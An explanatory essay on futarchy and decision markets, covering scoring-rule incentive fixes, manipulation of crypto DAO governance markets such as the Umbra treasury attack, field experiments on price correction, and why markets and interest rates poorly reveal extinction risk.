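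The critic calls the bias the default outcome of futarchy and Hanson thinks it is rare, but neither has data on how often it happens. The critic's best real example is Ford, where traders may have reasoned that management wouldn't test a built-in vacuum unless it had some merit. That reading requires some bets to have been refunded, which couldn't have happened if every feature had gone to a focus group. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report learning from Ford that some features never reached customers and that the company may have cancelled those bets. This makes the critic's reading possible, but it also suggests a more mundane explanation, that the data recorded some refunded bets as losses and so made the prices look too high.

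### A trader who gains from the worse choice

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that when the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest predicted chance of success, no scoring rule can give every trader a reason to report honestly. As Brown and McCormick (2026) summarize the problem in *Carroll Mechanisms*, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

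Suppose a council will build either a tram line or a bus lane, whichever the market gives the higher price for shortening commutes. The tram trades at 70 cents and the bus lane at 40. Ana, who bets last, knows that the true chances of shorter commutes are 85 percent with the tram and 80 percent with the bus lane. The market uses Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, with the liquidity parameter b set at $1,000.

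If she raises the tram to 85 cents, the council builds it and she makes $61 on average. If she leaves the tram alone and raises the bus lane to 80 cents, the council builds the bus lane and she makes $335. The bus lane pays more because its price was further from its true value. Her trade on the bus lane is honest, but she withholds what she knows about the tram, so commuters get the worse option.

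In the chief executive example, the chair could profit from a bad decision because the chair controlled it. Ana controls only her bets, but letting the market decide gives control of the decision to whoever trades last.

### Dividing by the chance of being chosen

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proposed a fix in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, however low its price, and pays each trader s(report, outcome)/φ, where s is the ordinary score and φ is the chance the chosen option had of being chosen. An option with a 1 percent chance therefore pays 100 times the ordinary score if chosen.

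A trader's score s on an option counts with probability φ and is divided by φ when it does, so the average payment is φ × (1/φ) × s = s. Each option therefore pays, on average, what it would pay in a separate market that always counted. Traders can bet without knowing φ, though *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) points out that they do need to trust that it isn't zero.

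Suppose the council follows the prices 98 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The option with the higher price then has a 99 percent chance of being chosen, and the other has a 1 percent chance. If Ana corrects both prices, she expects $61 from the tram and $335 from the bus lane, whichever has the higher price. She now gains nothing by leaving the tram's price uncorrected and would lose the $61.

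The same method removes the bias in the bronze bull example. Suppose the market would approve the statue with 99 percent probability in good times and 1 percent in bad times. Approvals in bad times are rare, but each one pays 100 times as much, so good and bad times count equally. The approval contract is then worth $94.90 and the rejection contract $95. These are the causal values, so the market rejects the statue. Statisticians correct unrepresentative surveys similarly, by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be included.

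The critic concludes that no payout can reward people for revealing a policy's effects while letting anyone act on what they reveal. Chen and colleagues' method does both, with prices guiding 98 percent of the council's decisions. Dynomight's theorem doesn't apply to this method because the theorem assumes that traders get refunds when an option's price is too low. But the method only works for traders who care only about their average winnings.

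The method makes individual bets extremely risky. When the coin picks the bus lane, Ana collects about $69,000 if commutes get shorter and owes about $110,000 if they don't. Her average profit is $335, but she would have to prove she could pay the $110,000.

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid debts by selling contracts. A bus-lane contract pays $100, or $1/φ, if the council builds the bus lane and commutes get shorter. Otherwise buyers get nothing back. If the lane has a 1 percent chance of being built, and an 80 percent chance of shortening commutes if built, the contract is worth 80 cents, the same as an ordinary contract. Buyers can't lose more than they pay, though they lose all of it 99.2 percent of the time. People may overpay for such a contract, as Kalshi's customers do for long shots.

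The sponsor has the opposite problem. It rarely pays out, but when it does, it may owe 100 times the usual amount. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this risk to a third party. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tests the scoring method in simulations. Software agents with different information learned from their scores to make better joint choices in a task where only the chosen option's result is visible. This is weak evidence about people, who, unlike software, may be discouraged by losing 99 bets in a row.

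### Random choices without larger payments

Hanson and others have suggested a simpler version, in which the organization makes a small share of its decisions at random and pays traders as usual. The critic shows that this achieves little. If a coin toss decides a fraction ε of cases, an 80 percent chance of approval in good times becomes (1 − ε) × 80% + ε × 50%, and the link between approval and good times weakens only by the factor 1 − ε. With ε at 5 percent, the bull's $6 signal falls to $5.70. The council of traders would reject the statue only if more than 98 percent of decisions were random.

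Hanson thinks that adopting policies at random is expensive and suggests randomly rejecting 5 percent of the proposals that the market would have accepted, which should make the price conditional on rejection reliable. But a reader of his blog asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and they would. If the market also rejects the bull for ordinary reasons, as the 80 and 20 percent figures assume, random rejections are a small part of the total, and the price conditional on rejection rises only from $92 to $92.29.

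Random rejection helps more if the belief about the bull is unfounded. Ana's rejection contracts, bought at $92 and worth $95, now count 5 percent of the time even if she can't change the decision. She expects to make 15 cents on each, while a week's interest on $92 at 4 percent a year is 7 cents. She and others like her will buy until the price reaches about $93.50, where the profit no longer covers the interest. That is still below the bull's $94.90, so the bull wins. To get the rejection price above $94.90, the market would have to hold traders' money for less than half a day or pay them interest on it.

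The critic adds that rejecting a proposal is not always the cautious choice, because randomly refusing a stimulus in a slump is the same as randomly choosing to let banks and companies fail.

### Paying out only on random decisions

Another design pays out only when chance makes the decision. Hanson gives the example of rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders bet on what would happen if the coin decided, and everyone else gets to use the prices. Dynomight suggested a similar scheme in 2022. An organization collects 100 proposals for experiments, opens markets on all of them and picks 5 at random to fund. It pays the traders who predicted those results, refunds the bets on the other 95 proposals and uses the forecasts from those markets.

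These prices should reflect the decision's causal effect, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the economy. Bets on the other decisions are refunded, so the critic is wrong to argue that traders will price in the market's influence on them. The critic's main objection, which is about people who want a particular decision, is much stronger.

Suppose a government must choose between two contractors, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, LLC. Honest Little Guy would do the better job, but Pork has more money. In 1 percent of cases (ε = 0.01), the government chooses by coin toss, and bets count only in those cases. In 80 percent of the remaining cases, it picks the contractor with the higher market price. If Pork keeps its own market price higher, it wins the contract through the price 79.2 percent of the time, while its bets on itself count only 0.5 percent of the time.

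If the contract is worth B and Pork bets L, its average gain is 0.792B − 0.005L. Pork expects to profit as long as L is less than 158.4B, which the critic rounds to 160B. For a $1 million contract, it could bet up to $158 million. A trader on the other side would need a similar sum and would profit only 0.5 percent of the time.

Pork's benefit is only its profit on the contract, which might be 10 percent of the price, so the limit falls from 160 to about 16 times the contract's value. But Pork wouldn't lose its whole stake if the bets counted. If it paid 60 cents for market contracts worth 50, it would lose a sixth of the money, so it could afford to bet six times as much. With both corrections, the limit is still very high, at about 95 times the contract's value.

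The critic is less convincing in claiming that other traders would stay away unless the price was wrong by a factor of about 1/ε, or 100. The error needed to attract them depends on how long the market holds their money. If the government tosses the coin when the market closes, it can refund the other bets at once. In a market that lasts a week, with interest at 4 percent a year, a contract has to be worth only about 15 percent more than its price to cover the lost interest. If the money is stuck for a year, the contract has to be worth nine times its price. Short markets would therefore attract some traders to bet against Pork, though a contractor could still safely push its price up by 10 percent.

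### Making rare payouts cheap

Several people have replied that traders don't need to set aside the full stake for a bet that has only a 1-in-200 chance of counting. A company could sell claims that pay $1 only if the coin toss makes a particular bet count. Each would be worth half a cent. Suppose Ben wants to buy a million contracts at 50 cents that are worth 60 cents. He would normally deposit $500,000 for an average profit of $500. If he could use the claims as his deposit, he would spend $2,500 for the same average profit, a return of 20 percent. This is close to Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, where the buyer also pays a small sum for a large payment in a rare case.

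The seller of the claims doesn't have to worry that buyers know more than it does, because the event is a coin toss. It needs enough money to pay when the toss comes up, but if it covers many markets whose tosses come up at different times, it can hold much less than the total it could owe across all of them.

An organization could also do without the insurer by running many markets at once. If it opens 1,000 markets and announces that it will cancel all but one, chosen at random, a trader can back a bet in every market with the same dollar, since only one of the bets will count. The sponsor can reuse its subsidy in the same way. This requires an organization with 1,000 questions, and traders would have to spread their research over all of them.

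Another proposal was to take orders without a deposit and bill traders only if the toss made their bets count. The critic objected that losers could refuse to pay, and that traders who risk nothing have no reason to be careful. Having traders buy claims in advance avoids both problems.

Smaller deposits can make price manipulation as expensive as it is in an ordinary market, but no more expensive. Suppose Pork holds its price 10 cents too high while other traders sell it 100,000 contracts. In an ordinary market this costs Pork $10,000. If the bets count only 0.5 percent of the time, the average cost falls to $50, but traders who need only a two-hundredth of the deposit can sell 200 times as many contracts, which brings the cost back to $10,000. A contractor with $100,000 of profit at stake would still pay that. The government would need a much larger market or a way to keep contractors and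 their friends from betting.

The random decisions also cause problems. Choosing between two contractors by coin toss in 1 percent of cases does little harm. The toss picks the worse one half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 percent of the difference between them. Nobody would accept a 1 percent chance of a coin toss deciding whether a country goes to war, so questions like that can't have markets of this kind. The critic also expects that if any proposal on the agenda had a small chance of becoming law by luck, political groups would fight to get their proposals onto it. Someone would then have to choose which proposals to include, without a market price to guide them.

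## Crypto projects governed by conditional markets

No government has adopted futarchy, but some crypto projects have. Most are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which hold their money in a software-controlled treasury and issue tokens that anyone can trade. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026, an average of about $2.3 million each.

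The best-known system is MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. It began by governing itself and now runs the same markets for other projects. Alea Research's *MetaDAO* explains that these projects need a decision market's approval to spend more than a monthly budget or create new tokens. A proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth more if the proposal passes than if it fails, so the token's price replaces the measure of national welfare in Hanson's version.

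### How a proposal passes or fails

Each proposal opens a pass market and a fail market in the project's token. Suppose Ana deposits 1,000 USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. As Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* describes, the software gives her 1,000 pass-dollars and 1,000 fail-dollars, each usable only in its own market. Tokens split in the same way. After the decision, traders convert the winning side's coins back into ordinary ones, and the software destroys the rest.

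In June 2026, holders of a token called ZKFG considered a buyout that would wind the project down and let them redeem their tokens for USDC. After three days of trading, a pass token cost 16.14 cents and a fail token 15.45 cents, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*. Suppose Ana thought the token would be worth 17 cents after a buyout. Her 1,000 pass-dollars would have bought 6,196 pass tokens. Because the proposal passed, these would now be real tokens, worth $1,053 if she was right. If it had failed, she would have turned her fail-dollars back into 1,000 USDC.

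The software compares each side's average price over the trading window, because a closing price would be easy to rig. Someone who raises the pass price by 20 percent for the last hour of a 72-hour window raises the average by only 0.3 percent. Spark's *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins* proposes a similar system that would ignore the first 24 hours and average the next 48.

Part of each project's trading pool supplies the liquidity for its conditional markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. When MetaDAO answered the questionnaire in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, its pool held about 299,000 META tokens and $925,000 in USDC. With those amounts, in the kind of pool that Neodyme reviewed, which keeps the product of the two amounts constant, about $9,200 of purchases would raise the price by 2 percent if nobody sold in response. Because so little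 money can move the price, the system depends on other traders to correct a false one.

### What the markets have decided

Individual projects use the markets sparingly. The ZKFG buyout, for example, was only that project's eighth proposal. Several of the known decisions were about selling tokens cheaply. In February 2024 traders rejected an offer from the investment firm Pantera Capital. In October 2025, after 878,800 USDC of trading, they rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new META to two venture capital firms at a 30 to 40 percent discount, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. The new tokens would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8 percent, so the discount would have cost them roughly 2 to 3 percent of their tokens' value.

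A trader named Ben Hawkins tried to force a similar deal through. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins proposed buying $50,000 of META below the market price and spent $250,000 on trades to make the proposal pass, but it failed. Hawkins can't have expected to lose $250,000, because no discount on $50,000 of tokens would justify that loss. The purchases in the pass market were in effect refunded when the proposal failed, and Hawkins's own account is titled "Stress Testing the Futarchy," so the aim may have been to see what would happen.

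These cases show that traders can reject proposals that offer a bad price, which are the easiest kind for them to judge. It is much harder to tell whether the approved proposals helped, because nobody can observe what the token would have been worth without them. MetaDAO's co-founder Kollan House thinks the method is better at preventing catastrophes than at making fine strategic choices, according to Solana Compass' *How MetaDAO Became Solana's Breakout Token Launchpad*.

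### The attempt to empty Umbra's treasury

The most serious known attack targeted Umbra, a privacy project that had raised money through MetaDAO and had a treasury of about $1.57 million. On July 31, 2026, someone proposed sending almost all of it to their own wallet.

According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker first pushed up the pass price with small purchases, then sold $103,600 of fail tokens, which drove the fail price down to 26 cents. Other traders then brought the pass price back below the fail price with an $86,000 sale of pass tokens and 67 further trades over eight minutes. The proposal failed, with pass tokens 17 percent cheaper than fail tokens. Trading totaled about $358,000, of which the attacker accounted for about $135,000.

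Blockworks contrasts this with BonkDAO, where token holders vote. A month earlier, an attacker had bought about $4.4 million of BonkDAO's tokens, met the 1 percent turnout requirement almost alone and approved a proposal that took an estimated $20 million. Few holders have a reason to vote, whereas anyone can profit by trading against a wrong price in a market. Blockworks concludes that trading against an attacker becomes more profitable as the attacker spends more.

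In an ordinary prediction market, people who trade against a manipulator profit on average, however long the false price lasts. In Umbra's markets, the price determined whether the proposal passed, and therefore which trades counted. People who bought cheap fail tokens could profit only if the proposal failed. If the attacker had kept the fail price low enough for long enough, the proposal would have passed, the software would have burned the fail tokens, and those buyers would have earned nothing, even though they were right that the price was too low.

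A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that manipulating only the fail market can therefore be riskless, since that market "evaporates" when the proposal passes. The attacker does still take some risk, because selling fail tokens leaves them with the matching pass tokens, which after a theft are tokens in an empty project. But this loss would be small compared with $1.57 million, and more than three quarters of the Umbra attacker's money went into the fail market.

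Traders can protect themselves by both buying fail tokens that are too cheap and selling pass tokens that are too expensive, because one of the two trades will count whatever happens. But selling pass tokens makes money only if the theft succeeds, and it requires having tokens or the money to create them.

The attack was also cheap. Even if the attacker had lost the entire $135,000 on each failure, one success in 11 attempts would have been profitable. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because the pass purchases didn't count and the fail tokens sold for most of what they were worth.

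### How long a false price lasts

Umbra's price recovered in minutes, but the proposal was obviously a theft. Experiments on ordinary prediction markets suggest that traders take longer to correct more plausible distortions.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to push the price away from its correct value. Prices were no less accurate, because other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. However, Rasooly and Rozzi caution in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) that laboratory markets usually involve students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that each study can afford only a handful of markets.

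They ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024, using 817 randomly selected markets with at least ten traders each. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in a third of the markets and lowered it by 5 points in another third, and they left the rest alone. They then measured the price gap between the raised and lowered markets.

| Time after the bet | Gap | Share of the original gap that had closed |
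|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0 |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

If a three-day decision had depended on these prices, at least three quarters of the distortion would have remained at the end. Markets with some trading in the 24 hours before the bet closed 51 percent of the gap in a week, compared with 19 percent for the others. The quarter of markets with the most traders closed 37 percent.

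Most Manifold users were playing for a currency they could only give to charity, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets with a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap closed somewhat faster but was still there after six days.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer reported that he had placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them before the race, and that the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors who see many races may roughly agree on what the odds should be. A DAO proposal is more like a Manifold question, because it is usually the only one of its kind and traders have little information besides the price.

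*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. A rich trader with a mistaken belief moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly. Neither study used prices to make decisions, so neither included the refunds that weaken price correction in a decision market.

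Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that very large price manipulations don't last, because other traders don't find them credible. If so, a proposer who wants to steal from a project would do better to take 2 percent of its value than all of it.

### How a proposer can raise the pass price

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to do this. In its examples, the token is worth $1.00 if a proposal fails, and the proposal passes if pass tokens cost at least $1.02.

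Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for their own consulting company to do work that the project doesn't need. The payment would lower the token's value to 98 cents. To get it approved, the proposer offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, losing 4 cents on each. The proposer profits if other people sell them fewer than 25 million tokens. If they sell 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens and gains $1 million.

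Holders who know the proposal is bad may still not sell, because the only way to object in the pass market is to give up the token if the proposal passes. Someone who bought the token because they expect it to reach $3 doesn't want to sell it for $1.02 over a 2-cent loss. When the whole treasury is at stake, as it was at Umbra, holders have a much stronger reason to sell.

Other proposers can deliver something valuable but do so only if enough traders bet against them. Suppose a project will pay $300,000 for a partnership that costs the proposer $180,000 to deliver. If the proposer does nothing, the token is worth 99 cents, so the proposer loses 3 cents on each token it buys to hold the price at $1.02. If skeptics sell 4 million tokens, the proposer loses $120,000, which is cheaper than doing the work. If they sell 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so the proposer delivers the partnership,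 and the tokens are then worth the $1.02 it paid.

A proposer can also discourage skeptics by being vague. In another example, a proposer charges $750,000 for trading services worth only $150,000 and says that the details are confidential. A skeptic who sells a million pass tokens at $1.02 will make $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks and lose $60,000 if the hidden details are good, so the skeptic should sell only if the chance of good details is below about 30 percent. Vagueness doesn't prove that a proposal is bad, because honest proposers sometimes stay vague so that they can buy pass tokens cheaply before revealing good news.

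Finally, the proposer can threaten the project. For example, a company that provides liquidity for the token might ask for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000 and say it will leave if the proposal fails. The grant would lower the token to 99 cents, but the company's departure would lower it to 96.5 cents, so the pass price is more than 2 percent higher and the grant is approved. Nobody has manipulated the market, and the prices correctly reflect that paying is better than refusing. But a project that always refused would receive fewer threats.

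### Who guards the gate

The post proposes a different defense for each problem, including the uncertain marketing campaign described earlier:

| Problem | Proposed defense |
|---|---|
| Holders won't sell over a small loss | Let people who don't own the token bet against it |
| The proposer delivers only under pressure | Require enforceable promises, and reject proposals without them |
| Vague terms scare off skeptics | Reject vague proposals before trading starts |
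| The proposer threatens to harm the project | Block or fine anyone who makes a threat |
| The proposal passes only if uncertain news is good | Settle bets only on decisions made at random |

Most of these defenses need someone to decide whether a promise is enforceable, a proposal is vague or a remark is a threat. The post concedes that these reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block proposals from others. It concludes that this kind of futarchy can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic, and that its defenses prevent some attacks on the market but require people to trust the reviewers.

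According to MetaDAO's answers in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a group directed by its development company can already remove or cancel proposals and upgrade the software. Any action needs three signatures, from a group of six according to one answer and five according to another. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. Spark's draft would also reduce central control by letting anyone open a market, which previously only Spark could do. Proposers would have to hold 50,000 of a particular token for three days, which would deter spam but not a thief willing to wait.

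A reader of the post argued that traders could protect a project without reviewers, and gave the example of a man who asked Kleros, an online arbitration project, to hire him at an inflated salary. The salary might cost 1 or 2 percent of the project's value, but the reader would value the token 5 to 10 percent lower if the proposal passed, because that would show that Kleros approves such requests. In the consulting example, a discount that large would raise the cost of buying 10 million tokens from $400,000 to between $700,000 and $1.2 million, which could make the attack unprofitable.

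The post's author replied that approving one bad proposal is mostly evidence that a project is already easy to exploit, and does little to make it easier. The extra discount is therefore the same decision selection bias that makes conditional prices misleading elsewhere, and a project that removed the bias would also lose the protection the discount provides. Many holders would keep their tokens despite a discount of 5 to 10 percent. The author found the argument more convincing against threats, where a lower pass price can change the decision, but a large enough threat would still work.

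### A token price as the goal

Even an honest proposal can raise the token's price without improving the project, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Under Hanson's futarchy, voters would choose a measure of welfare that officials calculate separately from the betting, but in a DAO, traders bet on the price of a token they can sell as soon as the decision is made.

Suppose a project has 10 million tokens worth $1 each and proposes spending $300,000 from its treasury on advertising. The advertising attracts buyers who push the price to $1.10 for a month. Then interest fades and the price falls to 97 cents, because the project has spent 3 cents per token. Traders who plan to sell during that month will pay well over $1.02 for pass tokens, so the proposal passes. A proposal to spend the same money on better software might fail if the benefits took three years to appear and buyers were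 slow to notice them.

A commentator quoted in Blockworks complains of similar pressure outside futarchy, saying investors push crypto projects to spend revenue on token buybacks while competitors reinvest theirs. Founders can have the same incentive. MetaDAO's 2024 pay plan releases 2 percent of the token supply to its founders for each $1 billion of market value, up to 10 percent at $5 billion. Their tokens would be worth $20 million at a market value of $1 billion and $500 million at $5 billion, so a fivefold rise in market value would increase their reward 25-fold.

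The critic who came up with the bronze bull example grants that futarchy may work better for crypto projects than for governments. Many tokens are worth whatever people believe they are worth. If traders think that building a bronze bull will raise a token's price, they buy the token and its price rises, which is what the holders wanted. On this view, the self-fulfilling beliefs that distort a government's decisions are harmless in a DAO, because confidence is the goal.

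This is a good answer for a token backed only by confidence, but a weaker one for a project like Umbra, which had a product and $1.57 million to spend on it. Its strength also depends on which holders the project is meant to serve. In the advertising example, people who sell at $1.10 gain 10 cents a token, while those who buy from them lose 13 cents when the price falls to $0.97. The 3-cent difference goes to the advertisers.

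## Markets on human extinction

Buyers of YES on human extinction gain nothing if they are right, because nobody would be left to pay them or sell them anything. Someone who bought cheap fail tokens at Umbra could also have judged the price correctly and ended up with nothing.

### Why the price carries almost no information

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out within five years, and Ana thinks the chance is 10 percent. If she buys YES, she can't gain at any price above zero, because she loses her stake if humanity survives and dies with everyone else if it doesn't.

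Ben considers buying NO for 1 − p dollars, where p is the price of YES. He collects $1 in five years if people survive and loses his stake if they don't, but in that case he would also have lost any money in a savings account. He can therefore compare the two investments only in the case where he survives. At 4 percent interest, the account would turn his 1 − p dollars into (1 − p) × 1.04⁵, or 1.217(1 − p). The exchange pays no interest on stakes, so NO is the better investment only if 1.217(1 − p) is less than $1, which means p must be above 17.8 cents.

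At any YES price from zero to 17.8 cents, neither Ana nor Ben can profit. The chance of extinction appears in neither calculation, so the range is the same whether the risk is one in a billion or one in two. (If Ben is frightened, he may prefer to spend his money now, but that only makes him less willing to buy NO.) Longer contracts have a wider range:

| Length of the contract | Highest YES price at which NO earns less than a savings account |
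|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents |
| 25 years | 62.5 cents |

If the exchange paid 4 percent interest on stakes, Ben would profit from buying NO at any YES price above zero, so the YES price would fall to zero, again regardless of the risk of extinction.

A trader might still buy YES at 5 cents, hoping to sell at 10 once other people are more worried, but that is a bet on the mood of other traders. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a platform to collect forecasts about mid-century, compares such forecasts with futures. The price of a wheat future must match the price of wheat when the contract expires, so traders have a reason to correct it earlier. A forecast about 2050 has no such anchor in the meantime, so noise and sentiment may dominate the price.

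In 2024, Manifold listed two almost identical questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, one at 7 percent and the other at 12 (Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*). The second was due to end in 2027 with no result, so traders couldn't win it by being right and had little reason to close the gap. For the same reason, an AI company could push an extinction price down to 1 cent, or campaigners could push it up to 15, and other traders would have no profitable way to push it back.

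Stock prices also leave out the risk of human extinction. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses an estimate that put the chance of a shock destroying at least 80 percent of capital at one in a hundred trillion. A more pessimistic estimate, based on past slumps, raised the chance to 0.6 percent over two centuries. Hanson adds that neither estimate could include extinction, because speculators wouldn't price an event that destroys all assets and investors.

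The risk of extinction can also distort contracts on other subjects. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the example of a bet that a die will show 4, 5 or 6, where a roll of 1 cancels the bet. The contract is worth 60 cents, although the chance of winning is 50 percent, because three of the five results that count are wins. Extinction cancels bets in the same way. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a laboratory builds a certain AI system, and building it has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone before the contract pays. A YES contract on the system being built is then worth 0.4/0.9, or about 44 cents, and it would be worth less if the system were more dangerous.

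### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on human extinction can only spend winnings paid before it happens. So in January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

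Doubling money in 13 years takes a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 5.5 percent a year. Caplan (2017) called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level. Like Ben, Caplan can ignore extinction, because it would wipe out his other savings too.

The deal reveals little more about Yudkowsky's beliefs. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was just a loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at less than 5.5 percent after inflation, that would have been the better choice however likely he thought extinction was. Yudkowsky also said the bet started as a joke. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to use Caplan's record to keep the world from ending. He warned readers not to take the bet as a firm statement of his views.

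A later bet is better evidence. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, by the same deadline. Because the deadline was less than four years away, the real interest rate is more than 18 percent a year. If Colbourn values a dollar now as much as a dollar in 2030, he can expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 50 percent, though someone short of cash might accept the deal with a much lower estimate.

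Colbourn also accepted a €10,000 bet that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would arrive within five years and was about 90 percent likely to cause doom. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Two people with such different estimates could agree on almost any odds, so the odds they chose don't indicate the actual risk.

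Prepaid bets also depend on the pessimist's ability to repay. As one of Caplan's readers pointed out, someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Requiring the pessimist to set the money aside would protect the optimist but defeat the purpose of prepaying, which is to let the pessimist spend the money before the predicted end.

Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. That follows only if they are nearly certain of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and accepts Colbourn's terms gets $250 now and repays $400 on average. A worried person may also care more about preventing the disaster than about spending before it.

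### Reading long-term interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for signs of extinction risk in an existing market. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become much richer. Either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings.

The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and growth is 1 percent, the interest rate is 2 percent. An annual risk of extinction raises ρ by roughly the same amount, so a 5 percent risk would raise the interest rate to about 7 percent. But 6 percent growth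 with no risk would also produce a rate of 7 percent.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that "doom" and "bliss," a future so rich that money no longer matters, have identical effects on asset prices in their model, because both make a bond worthless to its owner. A government therefore can't tell from interest rates whether investors expect bliss or extinction.

The evidence doesn't fit the theory neatly either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a later version by the same economists, studies US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simple model, the average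 release cut either the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points or expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points.

Interest rates could also fall without investors becoming less hopeful or less afraid, because AI progress might shift wealth toward shareholders and make everyone else more eager to hold safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If Maresca is right, rates could be low even when investors expect dramatic change.

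Real rates have risen this decade, but apparently not because of AI news. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that estimates of the US natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This partly repeats Andrews and Farboodi's result, because it uses their release dates.

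The main advantage of interest rates is that the government bond market is far too large for a laboratory or campaign group to manipulate. But a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, which adds up to almost 10 percent over a century, would raise interest rates by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as yields moved around the average AI release. Interest rates could therefore reveal extreme fear among investors, but they would probably not reveal a smaller risk that most people would still consider intolerable.

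### Refuge tickets and near misses

Hanson proposed trading an asset that would keep its value until shortly before extinction. In *Refuge Markets*, another post on Overcoming Bias, the asset is a ticket to a shelter on a particular date. The shelter might be in a mine, stocked with years of food and staffed by experts. If it closes its doors during a disaster, the ticket holders inside have a better chance of surviving.

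The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates and people's wealth, so *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally basic but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket indicates the danger. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

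Suppose a night at the resort costs $50. A buyer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a disaster will close the refuge that night, values a place inside at $1 million, and expects to get in half the time. A refuge ticket is then worth $50 more than a resort ticket, so it trades for two resort tickets. If a new policy left the danger unchanged but made the army more likely to seize the refuge, cutting the chance of admission to one in four, the refuge ticket would trade for only 1.5 resort tickets, and the policy would wrongly appear to make the world safer.

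Hanson accepts that prices mislead if a policy affects whether refuges honor their tickets, and asks which policies would plausibly do that. One of his readers expected the powerful to confiscate the tickets before any war. The market also can't measure the risk of a disaster that would kill the people in the refuge, because a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket in that case. It measures the chance of disasters bad enough to require a shelter but mild enough for one to work.

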